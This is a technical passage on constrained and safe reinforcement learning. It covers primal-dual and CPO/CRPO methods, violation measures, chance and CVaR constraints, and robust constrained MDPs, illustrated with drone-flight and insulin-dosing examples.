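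The step size $\eta$ sets how quickly the Lagrange multiplier changes. Suppose the drone starts with a multiplier of zero, uses $\eta = 0.1$ and finds the best policy for the current multiplier in every round. For the first 12 rounds, that policy is to always fly fast, and each round raises the multiplier by 0.07. When the multiplier reaches 0.84, the drone switches to flying slowly, which lowers the multiplier by 0.03 per round until flying fast is the best policy again. In the long run, 30 percent of the rounds are fast, because only that proportion balances the increases and decreases. Averaging the policies over all rounds gives the right policy, but no single round uses it, and stopping during a fast round gives a drone that always flies fast.

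Practical versions change the policy gradually, but they can still overshoot. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots to run in a circle without leaving a safe area, or to collect apples while avoiding bombs. Their primal-dual baseline usually ended with a policy that met the limit, but it broke the limit during training. In one task, a four-legged robot kept roughly to the limit until it learned to run, around iteration 350, and then its violations grew faster than the penalty weight could increase. Starting the penalty weight at 1,000 prevented violations in the simplest tasks but substantially reduced reward.

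Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the algorithm that Achiam and colleagues proposed, calculates a new price from scratch at every update. It relies on the *advantage* of an action, which is how much more total reward or cost to expect from taking that action once instead of following the current policy. With advantages $A_r$ for reward and $A_c$ for cost, each update solves

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}\big[A_r(s,a)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi_k) + \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[A_c(s,a)\big]}{1-\gamma} \le b, \qquad \overline{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_k) \le \delta$$

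The expectations are over states visited by the current policy $\pi_k$ and actions drawn from the candidate $\pi$, so CPO can assess a candidate without running it. The estimates are reliable only when the two policies are similar, so the last condition limits the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between them. When the policy is a neural network, CPO uses linear approximations of the reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence, solves this simpler problem, and shortens the step if the estimated cost is still too high. If no nearby policy appears feasible, it uses that update only to reduce the cost.

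In the experiments CPO kept the cost close to the limit throughout training. Its formal guarantee is much weaker. Starting from a feasible policy, one exact update can exceed the limit by as much as

$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\varepsilon_c}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\varepsilon_c$ is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$, $\delta = 0.01$ and $\varepsilon_c = 0.1$, this comes to 140. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the total can't exceed 100 under any policy, so in this case the bound rules nothing out. Achiam and colleagues recommend a safety factor for the practical algorithm. They added to the cost a learned estimate of the probability of entering an unsafe state soon, which improved compliance with the true limit.

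The theory of CPO also doesn't show that its updates lead to the best feasible policy. Xu, Liang and Lan (2020), in *CRPO*, proved such a result for a simpler method that has no Lagrange multiplier. CRPO (constraint-rectified policy optimization) estimates every cost at each iteration. If each cost is within its limit plus a small tolerance, CRPO records the policy and takes one step to increase the reward. Otherwise, it picks any cost above that threshold and takes one step to reduce it. At the end, it returns one of the recorded policies at random. In the one-state example, with small steps, the share of fast flight would climb to just over 0.3 and stay near that value, without the swings of the primal-dual method.

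For a finite table of states, Xu and colleagues prove that the loss of reward and the excess cost shrink in proportion to $1/\sqrt{T}$ after $T$ iterations, so halving them takes four times as many iterations. In the best comparable primal-dual result at the time, which was for neural-network policies, excess cost shrank as $1/T^{1/4}$, so halving it took 16 times as many. Even with the faster rate, the CRPO bound for the 1.92 million state-action pairs above guarantees an error in total reward of at most 1, on a scale where the maximum is 100, only after about two trillion iterations, leaving aside an unspecified constant.

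Xu and colleagues also compared CRPO with a primal-dual method on two small control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and swinging up a jointed arm, each with two limits. CRPO met the limits sooner and earned more reward, even though they had tuned the primal-dual method's step size. CPO and CRPO each beat primal-dual methods in their inventors' own tests on simple simulations. Much of the later theory returned to primal-dual methods and addressed their oscillation directly.

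### Steadier prices and tighter limits

A small penalty on the price itself makes the solution unique. Montenegro, Cesani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Deterministic Policies with Policy Gradients in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, add a term in $\frac{\omega}{2}\mu^2$ that discourages high prices. When the price takes its best value for each policy, this amounts to maximising

$$J_r(\pi) - \frac{1}{2\omega}\big(\max(0,\; J_c(\pi) - b)\big)^2$$

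In the drone example, the tie disappears and the unique best policy flies fast with probability $0.3 + 0.8\omega$. With $\omega = 0.01$ that is 0.308, so the drone slightly exceeds its limit. Montenegro and colleagues prove *last-iterate convergence*, meaning that the final policy, and not only the average over training, approaches the optimum. Earlier proofs of this kind applied to finite tables of states, and some allowed only one limit. Their proof covers continuous states and several limits, provided that every policy with a small enough gradient is close to optimal. That condition may not hold for a large neural network.

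They also prove convergence to the best deterministic policy when the operator switches off random exploration after training. Regulators and doctors may prefer a controller that always does the same thing in the same situation, but such a controller can earn less reward. If a drone has only two speeds, the best safe deterministic policy is to always fly slowly, which earns 0.2 instead of 0.44. The designer can reduce this loss by adding a speed in between.

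Training against a stricter limit can correct a small overshoot. In the example, lowering the limit from 0.3 to 0.292 makes the regularised policy fly fast exactly 30 percent of the time. *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Approach* (2021) proves that a primal-dual method that tightens the limits by a suitable margin can output a policy that is close to optimal and breaks none of the original limits.

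The margin reduces reward only slightly if Slater's condition holds with plenty of slack. The proof in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation … via Conservative Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Algorithm* (2022) blends the best policy with a safer one that beats the limit by $\xi$. If the limit is tightened by $\kappa$, the safer policy gets a weight of $\kappa/\xi$. The blend then meets the tighter limit and loses a fraction $\kappa/\xi$ of the difference in reward between the two policies. In the drone example, the slack $\xi$ is 0.3 and the difference in reward is 0.24, so lowering the limit from 0.3 to 0.27 gives a weight of 0.1 and a loss of 0.024. If the slack were only 0.03, the same margin would give a weight of 1, and the blend would consist entirely of the safer policy.

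A learner that doesn't know the transition kernel needs a wide safety margin at first and a narrower one later. If the margin shrinks too fast, violations accumulate, and if it shrinks too slowly, the learner gives up reward for longer than necessary. Agarwal and colleagues tighten the limit by a margin proportional to $\sqrt{\ln t / t}$ after $t$ steps, which shrinks about eightfold between step 10,000 and step one million. Their algorithm re-solves the programme over occupancy measures whenever the visits to some state-action pair have doubled. They prove that the average excess over the limit falls as $1/T$, so the total excess stays bounded however long the algorithm runs, though their "zero" violation still allows some early in training.

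Guarantees also differ in how they count violations. In the primal-dual example, fast rounds exceed the limit by 0.7 and slow rounds fall short of it by 0.3, so the net excess is zero. Counting only the excesses gives an average of 0.21 per round. This stricter count is the *strong violation*, and most guarantees before 2023 don't limit it. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) combines shrinking margins with penalties that stabilize both the Lagrange multiplier and the policy. It proves that the total strong violation grows at most logarithmically during training and that the final policy converges. In earlier methods with a convergent final policy, the total grew almost in proportion to the number of episodes.

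This guarantee slows the improvement in reward: in Zuo and colleagues' bound, the average reward lost per episode shrinks as $T^{-1/6}$ over $T$ episodes. Halving it therefore takes 64 times as many episodes, compared with four times for the best methods that guarantee only an average policy. Their algorithm also requires the size of the Slater margin in advance, and they tested it only on small tables of states. For a system that learns on patients, I would still prefer their way of counting violations, because one patient's safe week does not make up for another's severe low blood sugar.

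*Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (Yu, Bae and Lee, 2026) replaces the multiplier with a running total of excess cost, which it adds to the state. The higher the total, the larger the penalty for adding to it, up to a maximum. The drone would fly fast while its total was low and slow down when it rose, under one fixed reward. This method handles long-run averages, which suit a clinic's records better than discounted totals do. Net violation and lost reward both grow as $\sqrt{T}$, the best possible rate apart from logarithmic factors. Because the violation is net, safe steps can offset unsafe ones.

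### Non-linear utilities

Ordinary reinforcement learning depends on the *Bellman equation*, by which the value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

$$V^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\, V^\pi(s')\Big]$$

The equation needs a reward that doesn't depend on what the policy does elsewhere. A general utility may not provide one, because its shadow reward can change with the policy, as it does for entropy. Zhang, Koppel and colleagues (2020) point out in *Variational Policy Gradient Method for Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* that the value function is then not well defined, and that methods built on it, such as Q-learning, no longer apply.

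It is still possible to improve the policy by small steps. Let $\theta$ be the policy's adjustable parameters. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla_\theta F(d^{\pi_\theta}) = \sum_{s,a} z(s,a)\, \nabla_\theta d^{\pi_\theta}(s,a), \qquad z(s,a) = \frac{\partial F}{\partial d(s,a)}$$

If the shadow reward $z$ is held fixed at its value for the current policy, the right-hand side is the gradient of an ordinary expected return with reward $z$. An algorithm can therefore calculate $z$, take one policy-gradient step, and calculate $z$ again. The steps have to be small. Suppose a drone splits its time 80–20 between two zones. The shadow reward favours the less-visited zone, but a drone that fully optimised this reward would stay there permanently, and the entropy of its time split would fall from 0.50 to zero.

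Calculating $z$ seems to require an estimate of the whole occupancy measure, which is slow when there are many states. Zhang and colleagues avoid this by rewriting a concave utility as

$$F(d) = \inf_z\; \big[\langle d, z\rangle - F^*(z)\big]$$

where $F^*$ is a known function derived from $F$. For any candidate $z$, the first term is an expected return, which the algorithm can estimate from sample runs. It searches for the right $z$ and the gradient together, and the error in the gradient shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$ with $n$ runs.

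Zhang and colleagues show why small steps need not get stuck at a poor solution, even though the utility is generally not concave in the policy. If the utility is concave in the occupancy measure and a better occupancy measure exists, the utility starts rising immediately along the straight line from the current measure to the better one. When policies and occupancy measures correspond one to one, the policy can follow that line, so some small change must improve it. With smooth gradients, the shortfall in utility shrinks as $1/t$ after $t$ steps. The correspondence holds for a table of action probabilities if every state has some chance of being the starting state. Neural networks don't usually satisfy it, because different weights can produce the same policy.

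Zhang and colleagues tested the method on a small grid that represents a frozen lake with obstacles. They used a penalty that rose steeply near the permitted cost instead of a hard limit. Stronger penalties reduced both collisions and reward, so the designer again had to choose the penalty's weight.

Zahavy and colleagues turn the problem into a game in which a *cost player* sets the reward for each round and a *policy player* responds with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm. If the drone has spent every round so far in one zone, the cost player gives the other zone a higher reward, and the drone goes there next. After two rounds, the drone's average time in each zone is equal, although each round covered only one zone. With suitable algorithms for both players, the score of the average occupancy measure after $K$ rounds is within an amount proportional to $1/\sqrt{K}$ of the best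 achievable score. The primal-dual method is a special case in which the cost player can change only the price. The final reward alone doesn't identify the solution, just as a price of 0.8 didn't identify the safe drone. Instead, a single policy is recovered by averaging the occupancy measures and dividing by the state totals. The method assumes that the cost player knows how much time each policy spends in each state, which in practice it has to estimate.

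More recent work tries to make that estimate manageable. *On the Global Optimality of Policy Gradient Methods in General Utility Reinforcement Learning* (Barakat and colleagues, revised October 2025) proves that policy-gradient methods reach the global optimum for concave utilities. It extends the result to large state spaces by choosing, from a limited family of occupancy measures, the one that makes the observed data most likely, so the number of samples depends on the size of that family instead of the number of states. *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Lin, Magd and Vaswani, 2026) assumes that transition probabilities are linear in known features of the states and actions. If its algorithm reuses runs from earlier policies, halving the error takes about four times as many runs, the same as for ordinary rewards, apart from an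 error that depends on the family of policies. If it collects fresh runs at every step, halving the error takes 16 times as many.

The algorithms of Zhang et al., Barakat et al. and Lin et al. each maximise a single utility, and Lin et al. include safety as a penalty for exceeding a limit. Zahavy et al. also allow separate convex limits, with a multiplier for each, but leave part of the analysis open. Ying et al. keep the limit separate too. They cite a result that strong duality holds and the optimal multiplier is bounded, as in the linear case, if the objective is concave, the limits are convex and Slater's condition is met.

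## Does a limit on average cost keep a single patient or flight safe?

A limit on average cost does not by itself keep a single patient or flight safe. Suppose each day is one episode, and every five-minute glucose reading below 70 mg/dL has a cost of 1. Under a steady insulin policy, the patient has one low reading every day. Under an erratic policy, the patient has none for 99 days and then 100 in one day, which is 8 hours and 20 minutes of low glucose. Both policies average a cost of 1 per day, so any limit on expected cost either accepts both or rejects both, even though the erratic policy could put its patient in hospital and the steady policy's patient would hardly notice the low readings.

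An optimal policy can be erratic too. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) give an example in which a policy repeatedly chooses either to continue, which adds 1 to the total, or to stop for good. The goal is to make the average total as large as possible without exceeding 1. A policy based only on the current state has to continue with the same probability every time, and the best probability is $1/(1+\gamma)$, or about 0.503 when $\gamma = 0.99$. About half the runs then stop immediately with a total of 0, and about a quarter exceed 1. A policy that also takes its last choice into account can continue once and then stop, for a total of exactly 1 in every run. Both policies are equally good under the constrained MDP because their averages are the same.

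### Limits on single episodes and single steps

A chance constraint limits the probability that anything unsafe happens during an episode. In the form given by Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it reads

$$\Pr\big(s_t \text{ is unsafe for some } t \le T\big) \;\le\; \delta$$

where $T$ is the last step. An episode with one unsafe step counts the same as an episode with a hundred.

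*Conditional value at risk* (CVaR) takes severity into account. At level $\alpha$ it is the average cost of the worst fraction $\alpha$ of episodes. If $C$ is the total cost of an episode and $(x)_+$ means $x$ when $x$ is positive and zero otherwise, then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_k \Big[\,k + \tfrac{1}{\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(C-k)_+\big]\Big]$$

The best $k$ is the cost at which the worst fraction begins.

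A step-wise constraint applies to every decision separately. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues (2026), in *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints*, require each chosen action's mean cost to stay within a threshold. They find the safe actions by working backwards from the last step. An action is safe if its mean cost is within the threshold and every state it could lead to has a safe action. A dose that is harmless now is therefore unsafe if it has any chance of leading to a state where no safe dose remains. They measure the strong violation described earlier, but count it step by step.

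The two insulin policies do very differently under these limits:

| Limit | Steady: 1 low reading every day | Erratic: 100 low readings, 1 day in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost per day at most 1 | Met (1) | Met (1) |
| Chance of any low reading at most 1% | Broken (100%) | Met (1%) |
| Average cost of the worst 1% of days at most 10 | Met (1) | Broken (100) |
| No step with a cost above 0.5 | Broken | Broken |

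The chance constraint and the CVaR limit give opposite answers, so neither is always stricter. The CVaR limit seems right for mild low glucose, because the harm depends on how long the low lasts. A drone can injure someone in a single step, so it is better to limit the probability of any collision.

A step-wise limit also has a weakness, since small costs can add up. A policy with a cost of 0.5 at each of a day's 288 steps passes the last test in the table, even though its total is 144. Wachi and colleagues describe a weaker version of the limit that averages the cost at each time of day over all episodes. If the erratic policy has a bad day at random one day in a hundred, its average cost at any given time is at most 0.01, so it meets even a very tight threshold.

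### Turning a probability into an average

A sufficiently tight average limit can still enforce a chance constraint. Let the cost be 1 at each unsafe step, without discounting, and let $N$ be the number of unsafe steps in an episode. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[N] \;=\; \Pr(N \ge 1)\;\times\;\mathbb{E}[N \mid N \ge 1]$$

The last factor is the average number of unsafe steps in an episode that has any, so it is at least 1. So if the expected count is at most $\delta$, the probability of any unsafe step is also at most $\delta$. The converse is false, because the erratic policy has a 1 percent chance of a low day but an expected count of 1.

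The last factor also shows how much stricter the average limit is. Suppose a doctor will accept low readings on 5 percent of days, and a day with any low readings has six on average. Limiting the expected number of low readings per day to 0.05 allows them on only 0.83 percent of days, which is six times stricter than the doctor asked for.

Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, work out how much reward this can cost. An episode has $T+1$ steps, so limiting the expected count to $\delta$ means limiting the share of unsafe steps to $\delta/(T+1)$. Every policy that meets this strict limit meets the chance constraint. In turn, every policy that meets the chance constraint has a share of unsafe steps of at most $\delta$, because only a fraction $\delta$ of its episodes have any. The best reward under the chance constraint,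 $P^*$, must lie between the best rewards under the strict and loose limits. If $\hat P$ is the best reward under the strict limit and $\hat\mu$ is its Lagrange multiplier, then

$$\hat P \;\le\; P^* \;\le\; \hat P + \hat\mu\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}$$

With a multiplier of 10 and $\delta = 0.05$, the strict limit reduces total reward by at most 0.5. The multiplier is larger when safety is harder to achieve, so the bound is weakest for the hardest problems. The result also assumes that the policy class can represent any policy.

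Chen, Subramanian and Paternain compared penalties on the probability of an unsafe episode with penalties on the share of unsafe steps in a simulated navigation task with five obstacles. They tested a range of fixed weights for each penalty. For the same proportion of safe episodes, penalising the probability of an unsafe episode gave a higher average reward.

The probability of staying safe is harder to learn from because it isn't a sum of costs over steps. Their basic method scores each action by whether the whole episode stayed safe, so one late collision counts against every earlier action, including the good ones. A second version replaces the later part of the episode with an estimate of the probability of staying safe from that point on, which made the learning signal less noisy. In *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026) trained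 a small drone under a chance constraint, and they also say that such constraints are not equivalent to limits on average cost.

If the episode ends at the first unsafe step, $N$ can only be 0 or 1, so its average equals the probability of an unsafe step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes a standard way to arrange this, in which any violation sends the agent to a failure state that it can't leave. Assigning a cost of 1 on entering that state and 0 afterwards makes the average total cost equal the crash probability. This suits a drone because a crash ends its flight.

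Because a patient still needs treatment after a low glucose reading, the designer can instead add one bit to the state that records whether an unsafe step has already happened, and assign a cost only to the first unsafe step. For episodes of fixed length, the state should also include the time. The chance constraint then becomes an ordinary linear constraint on a larger state space, so the earlier results on strong duality apply. However, this cost does not discourage further violations after the first, so a hospital would need a second cost for prolonged low glucose.

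Discounting breaks this equality. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a crash at step 200 counts as 0.13, so a limit of 0.01 would allow a 7.5 percent chance of crashing at that step. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) notes that a discounted total is equivalent to an undiscounted one over an episode of random length. At this discount factor and five minutes per step, the average length would be a little over eight hours. The paper tightens its limits so that the policy stays safe with the required probability up to a chosen time. Multiplying the limit by $\gamma^{T_0}$, where $T_0$ is the number of steps to protect, is sufficient, but for a full day of insulin dosing it makes the limit about 18 times stricter.

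### Tracking the cost so far

Moghimi and Ávila Pires limit each episode's excess over a budget $b$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(C-b)_+\big] \le 0$$

This is a limit on a utility of the return. An episode's excess over budget is never negative, so the average excess can be zero only if no episode goes over budget. In practice, the algorithm allows a tiny average excess and relies on imperfect estimates, so some episodes still go over.

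To meet such a limit, a policy must account for the cost accumulated so far. Moghimi and Ávila Pires therefore add a variable called the *stock* to the state. It starts at $-b$ and increases by the cost of each step. A drone with 60 units of charge would start at −60 and reach −15 after using 45 units. It should then head home, even from a place where it could safely keep working at −50.

The algorithm also learns the distribution of future cost, which it represents with 100 quantiles, because the average is not enough to keep each flight safe. The drone in the earlier example had enough battery for the average flight but crashed on half its flights.

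During training, each episode begins with a random budget between 0 and 30, and the algorithm keeps a separate Lagrange multiplier for each of 31 starting budgets. The operator can then choose a limit after training by setting the starting budget. In CarGoal1, a task where a simulated car drives to a series of goals while avoiding hazards, lowering the budget from 25 to 5 reduced the average cost from 11.0 to 2.2 and the average return from 33.3 to 30.1. A clinic could likewise set a tighter limit for a frail patient without retraining.

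The tests used Safety Gymnasium, a collection of simulated robot tasks whose standard limit is an average cost of 25 per episode. With a budget of 25, the new method met this limit in all 16 navigation tasks and earned more reward than each of seven earlier methods. On CarGoal1, it earned 33.3, while the best of the seven to meet the limit earned 18.7. The best earlier result that Moghimi and Ávila Pires know of is 29.08, from a method that plans with a learned model. The new method also matched or beat the others on six tasks that limit a robot's speed, but for these Moghimi and Ávila Pires chose the best of four budgets for each task. With a budget of 25, the average cost was slightly over the limit in two of the six.

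They also trained variants of their own algorithm, which separates the effect of the limit from the effect of better learning techniques. On CarGoal1 with a budget of 25, the results were:

| Variant | Average return | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excess limit, one policy for all budgets | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
| Excess limit, trained for this budget only | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |
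| Average limit, one policy for all budgets | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Average limit, no stock | 36.7 | 19.2 | 29.2% | 48.1 |

The excess limit clearly reduced the number and size of the overruns, but it doesn't explain the high returns. The plain variant with an average limit and no stock met the benchmark's limit and had higher returns than the full method on CarGoal1 and two other navigation tasks, though its average cost was above 25 on 11 of the 16. Much of the advantage over earlier methods on CarGoal1 therefore comes from standard improvements that all the variants share, such as learning the distribution of returns.

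The excess limit also did not keep every episode within budget. In the navigation tasks, between 0.2 and 20.5 percent of the full method's episodes exceeded the budget of 25. The rate was highest on CarGoal2, a harder version of the driving task, where the episodes over budget cost 45.8 on average. Moghimi and Ávila Pires acknowledge having no theoretical guarantees for the algorithm. An operator who needs 99 percent of flights to land with charge left would have to measure the failure rate separately.

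### One patient is one trial

General utilities have a related problem. The occupancy measure $d^\pi$ is an average over infinitely many episodes. One episode produces its own record of time spent, $\hat d$, which varies from run to run and whose average is $d^\pi$. For a non-linear utility $F$, in general

$$F\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat d\,]\big) \;\ne\; \mathbb{E}\big[F(\hat d\,)\big]$$

Suppose a drone tosses a coin before take-off and spends the whole flight over either the north field or the south field. Averaged over many flights, its occupancy measure is split evenly between the two fields, which gives the highest possible entropy, 0.69. But each flight has an entropy of zero, because it leaves one field unobserved.

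*Solving General-Utility Markov Decision Processes in the Single-Trial Regime with Online Planning* (2025) notes that the best policy for one trial can differ from the best policy for the average. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon General-Utility Markov Decision Processes* (2024) shows that this mismatch can remain even when episodes never end, both with discounting and with long-run averages. With discounting, it can remain because early steps carry most of the weight. For example, when $\gamma = 0.99$, the first 100 steps carry 63 percent of the weight however long the episode continues.

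For a linear utility the two sides are equal, though one patient's record can still exceed a limit that the average meets.

Santos, Vital and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Aware General-Utility Markov Decision Processes*, apply the utility to each episode's record and then evaluate the whole distribution of scores. In their introductory example, a robot should divide its time evenly among three rooms, but the passage to the third may damage it beyond repair. A risky policy tries the passage and usually covers all three rooms, while a cautious policy alternates between the two safe ones and gets the same middling score every time.

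To choose between such policies, Santos and colleagues use the *entropic risk measure*. For a score $Z$ where lower is better, it is

$$\mathrm{ERM}_\beta(Z) = \frac{1}{\beta}\,\ln \mathbb{E}\big[e^{\beta Z}\big]$$

When $\beta$ is close to zero, this value is nearly the average cost, and a larger $\beta$ gives more weight to bad outcomes. Suppose a cautious policy always has a cost of 0.6, while a risky one has a cost of 0.4 with probability 0.9 and 0.9 with probability 0.1. At $\beta = 1$, the risky policy's value is 0.46, which is better than the cautious policy's 0.6. At $\beta = 10$, the risky policy's value rises to 0.68, so the cautious policy is better.

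The best policy again needs a memory, this time of more than a single number. Santos and colleagues add a running occupancy to the state, with one entry for each state-action pair, and apply the whole cost at the end of the episode. This turns the task into an ordinary finite-horizon problem with a risk measure as its objective. The number of possible occupancies grows too quickly with the length of the episode for the algorithm to prepare an action for each in advance, so it chooses actions by simulating possible futures from the current state. With enough simulations, this gets as close to the best value as desired.

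In one test, a robot had to spread its time over a 10-by-10 grid in which some squares could trap it. Over 128 runs, an almost risk-neutral setting produced an average cost of 0.167 and a worst cost of 0.93. The most cautious setting raised the average to 0.30 and lowered the worst to 0.48, mostly by avoiding the difficult squares. In another test, the robot had to fetch two resources without being defeated by enemies. With the most cautious setting, it was never defeated, but in 82 percent of runs it brought back nothing or only the less important resource.

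The method minimises risk but doesn't enforce a limit. Its proofs also require a bounded utility that changes gradually with the occupancy. This rules out the earlier encoding, which assigns plus infinity to any policy that breaks a limit, so the clinical glucose targets would need a smoother penalty.

### The case for average limits

The main argument for average limits is that they are practical. Wachi and colleagues say they are popular because an expected cost has the same form as an expected reward, so the same learning algorithms and much of the same theory apply to both. Chance constraints are hard to solve directly, and most work on them relies on approximations or extra assumptions. Guaranteeing safety also usually reduces reward. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* adds that a designer who knew the transition probabilities could impose the chance constraint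 directly, but a learner has to estimate everything from experience.

Their other argument is that a designer who worries about bad episodes can tighten the limit. Markov's inequality makes this precise. For any cost that is never negative,

$$\Pr(C \ge b) \;\le\; \frac{\mathbb{E}[C]}{b}$$

Keeping the average cost below 0.25 guarantees that the probability of reaching 25 is below 1 percent. This limit is usually far stricter than necessary. For example, a policy that has a cost of exactly 1 in every episode never comes near 25, but its average exceeds the limit.

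Moderately tightening the average limit can work well in practice, as Moghimi and Ávila Pires's results suggest. On CarGoal1, they trained a variant that tracked the stock but had an average limit of 5. It earned 34.0 with an average cost of 6.1, compared with 33.3 and 11.0 for the full method with a budget of 25. Markov's inequality guarantees only that at most 24 percent of the variant's episodes reached a cost of 25, and the true figure may be much lower. A designer who tightens the average limit should therefore count the bad episodes in testing, because the average doesn't show how many there were.

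## What changes when the real environment differs from the simulator?

A drone can meet a limit in the simulator and break it in the real environment. Suppose it is fifty steps from home, and each step uses 1 unit of charge, or 2 in a gust. The flight home must use no more than 57 units on average. In the simulator, one step in ten has a gust, so the flight uses an average of 55 units and meets the limit. If gusts really occur on one step in five, the average rises to 60 units, which exceeds the limit.

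An operator who knows only that the gust probability is at most 0.2 can plan for 0.2. A flight of $n$ steps then uses $1.2n$ units on average, so the drone can go at most 47 steps from home. With the simulator's probability of 0.1, it could go 51 steps.

Even when a plan accounts for the worst gust probability, individual flights can exceed the limit because it still applies to an average. If gusts are independent and occur on one step in five, about a third of 47-step flights use more than 57 units.

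### The robust constrained MDP

The *nominal environment* is the simulator or estimated model in which the policy trains, and $\hat P$ is its kernel. The *uncertainty set* $\mathcal{P}$ contains every kernel that the designer considers possible for the real environment. In the drone example, it has one kernel for each gust probability from 0 to 0.2. If $J_r(\pi,P)$ and $J_{c_i}(\pi,P)$ are the expected return and costs of policy $\pi$ under kernel $P$, the *robust constrained MDP* is

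$$\max_\pi\; \min_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_r(\pi,P) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{P\in\mathcal{P}} J_{c_i}(\pi,P) \le b_i, \qquad i = 1,\dots,m$$

*Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues, 2020) uses this form with a single cost, and Wang and colleagues use the equivalent form with minimum utilities. A feasible policy must now meet every limit under every kernel in the set.

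The worst kernel for the reward may not be the worst kernel for a cost. Suppose an insulin policy has these results, invented for illustration, in three simulated patients:

| Response to insulin | Time from 70 to 180 mg/dL | Time below 70 mg/dL |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker than expected | 60% | 1% |
| As in the nominal model | 74% | 3% |
| Stronger than expected | 76% | 6% |

The robust problem gives this policy a reward of 60 percent and a cost of 6 percent, although no single patient has both results. A cost limit of 4 percent makes the policy infeasible, even though the nominal patient is well within it. For a second limit, on high glucose, the worst case would be the weak responder. Checking each limit against a different patient is reasonable because the policy has to be safe for all of them.

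Mankowitz and colleagues also define a version that uses the worst kernel only for the cost and evaluates the reward in a single environment. They recommend it where changes in the environment affect the constraint much more than the return. If that single environment is the nominal one, the insulin policy's reward would be 74 percent and its cost would still be 6 percent. This version seems sensible for medicine, where a doctor may accept a smaller benefit in an unusual patient but not a dangerous dose.

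### Ways to define the set

According to Grand-Clément's lecture notes, *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), most uncertainty sets used in applications contain the transition kernels within a certain distance of an estimated kernel. The choice of distance determines which model errors the set covers. Suppose that after a certain insulin dose, the nominal model assigns probability 0.9 to a normal reading of 100 mg/dL, 0.1 to a low reading of 65 and 0 to a severe low of 45. The expected future cost is 1 from the normal state, 6 from the low state and 40 from the severe state, so the average under the nominal model is 1.5.

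| Set | Permitted change | Worst probabilities (normal, low, severe) | Expected future cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nominal model only | None | 0.90, 0.10, 0 | 1.50 |
| Contamination, 0.05 | Replace 5% of the nominal distribution with any other | 0.855, 0.095, 0.05 | 3.43 |
| Total variation, 0.05 | Move at most 0.05 of probability | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 3.45 |
| L∞ ball, 0.05 | Change each probability by at most 0.05 | 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 3.45 |
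| KL divergence, 0.05 | Keep $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\hat p)$ at or below 0.05 | 0.793, 0.207, 0 | 2.03 |
| Wasserstein, 1 mg/dL | Move readings by at most 1 mg/dL on average | 0.90, 0.05, 0.05 | 3.20 |

The radii are measured differently, so the table can't be used to rank the sets by caution. An L1 ball limits the sum of the absolute changes in probability, which is twice the total variation, so an L1 radius of 0.1 gives the same result as the total variation row. The L∞ ball allows much larger changes when there are many outcomes. With ten equally likely outcomes and a radius of 0.05, five probabilities can rise by 0.05 while the other five fall by 0.05, which moves 0.25 of the total probability.

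Every model in a KL set, whatever the set's radius, gives zero probability to outcomes that are impossible in the nominal model. If a severe low after this dose has zero probability in the simulator, the KL set can't account for it either. This is a serious weakness in a safety method, because simulators often leave out rare events.

The Wasserstein distance depends on both how much probability moves and how far it moves. In the table, moving 0.05 of probability from a reading of 65 to one of 45 uses up the whole allowance, because $0.05 \times 20 = 1$. This suits physical quantities, where small prediction errors are more plausible than large ones. Grand-Clément applies the same distance to a distribution over several estimated kernels instead of a distribution over the next state.

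### Rectangular sets and the robust Bellman equation

The table covers one state and one action, but a full kernel needs a distribution for every state-action pair. An uncertainty set is *sa-rectangular* if a permitted distribution can be chosen for each pair independently of the others. It is *s-rectangular* if the choices are independent across states but may be linked across the actions within a state.

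With an sa-rectangular set, an algorithm can find the worst case one pair at a time. Let $V_c^\pi(s)$ be the worst expected cost of policy $\pi$ from state $s$ onward. It satisfies the *robust Bellman equation*

$$V_c^\pi(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[c(s,a) + \gamma \max_{p\in\mathcal{P}_{s,a}} \sum_{s'} p(s')\,V_c^\pi(s')\Big]$$

where $\mathcal{P}_{s,a}$ is the set of permitted next-state distributions for that pair. For a reward, the maximum becomes a minimum. An algorithm can start with any guess for $V_c^\pi$ and apply the right-hand side repeatedly, and the largest error shrinks by a factor of at least $\gamma$ each time. At $\gamma = 0.99$, about 460 rounds are enough to reduce it a hundredfold.

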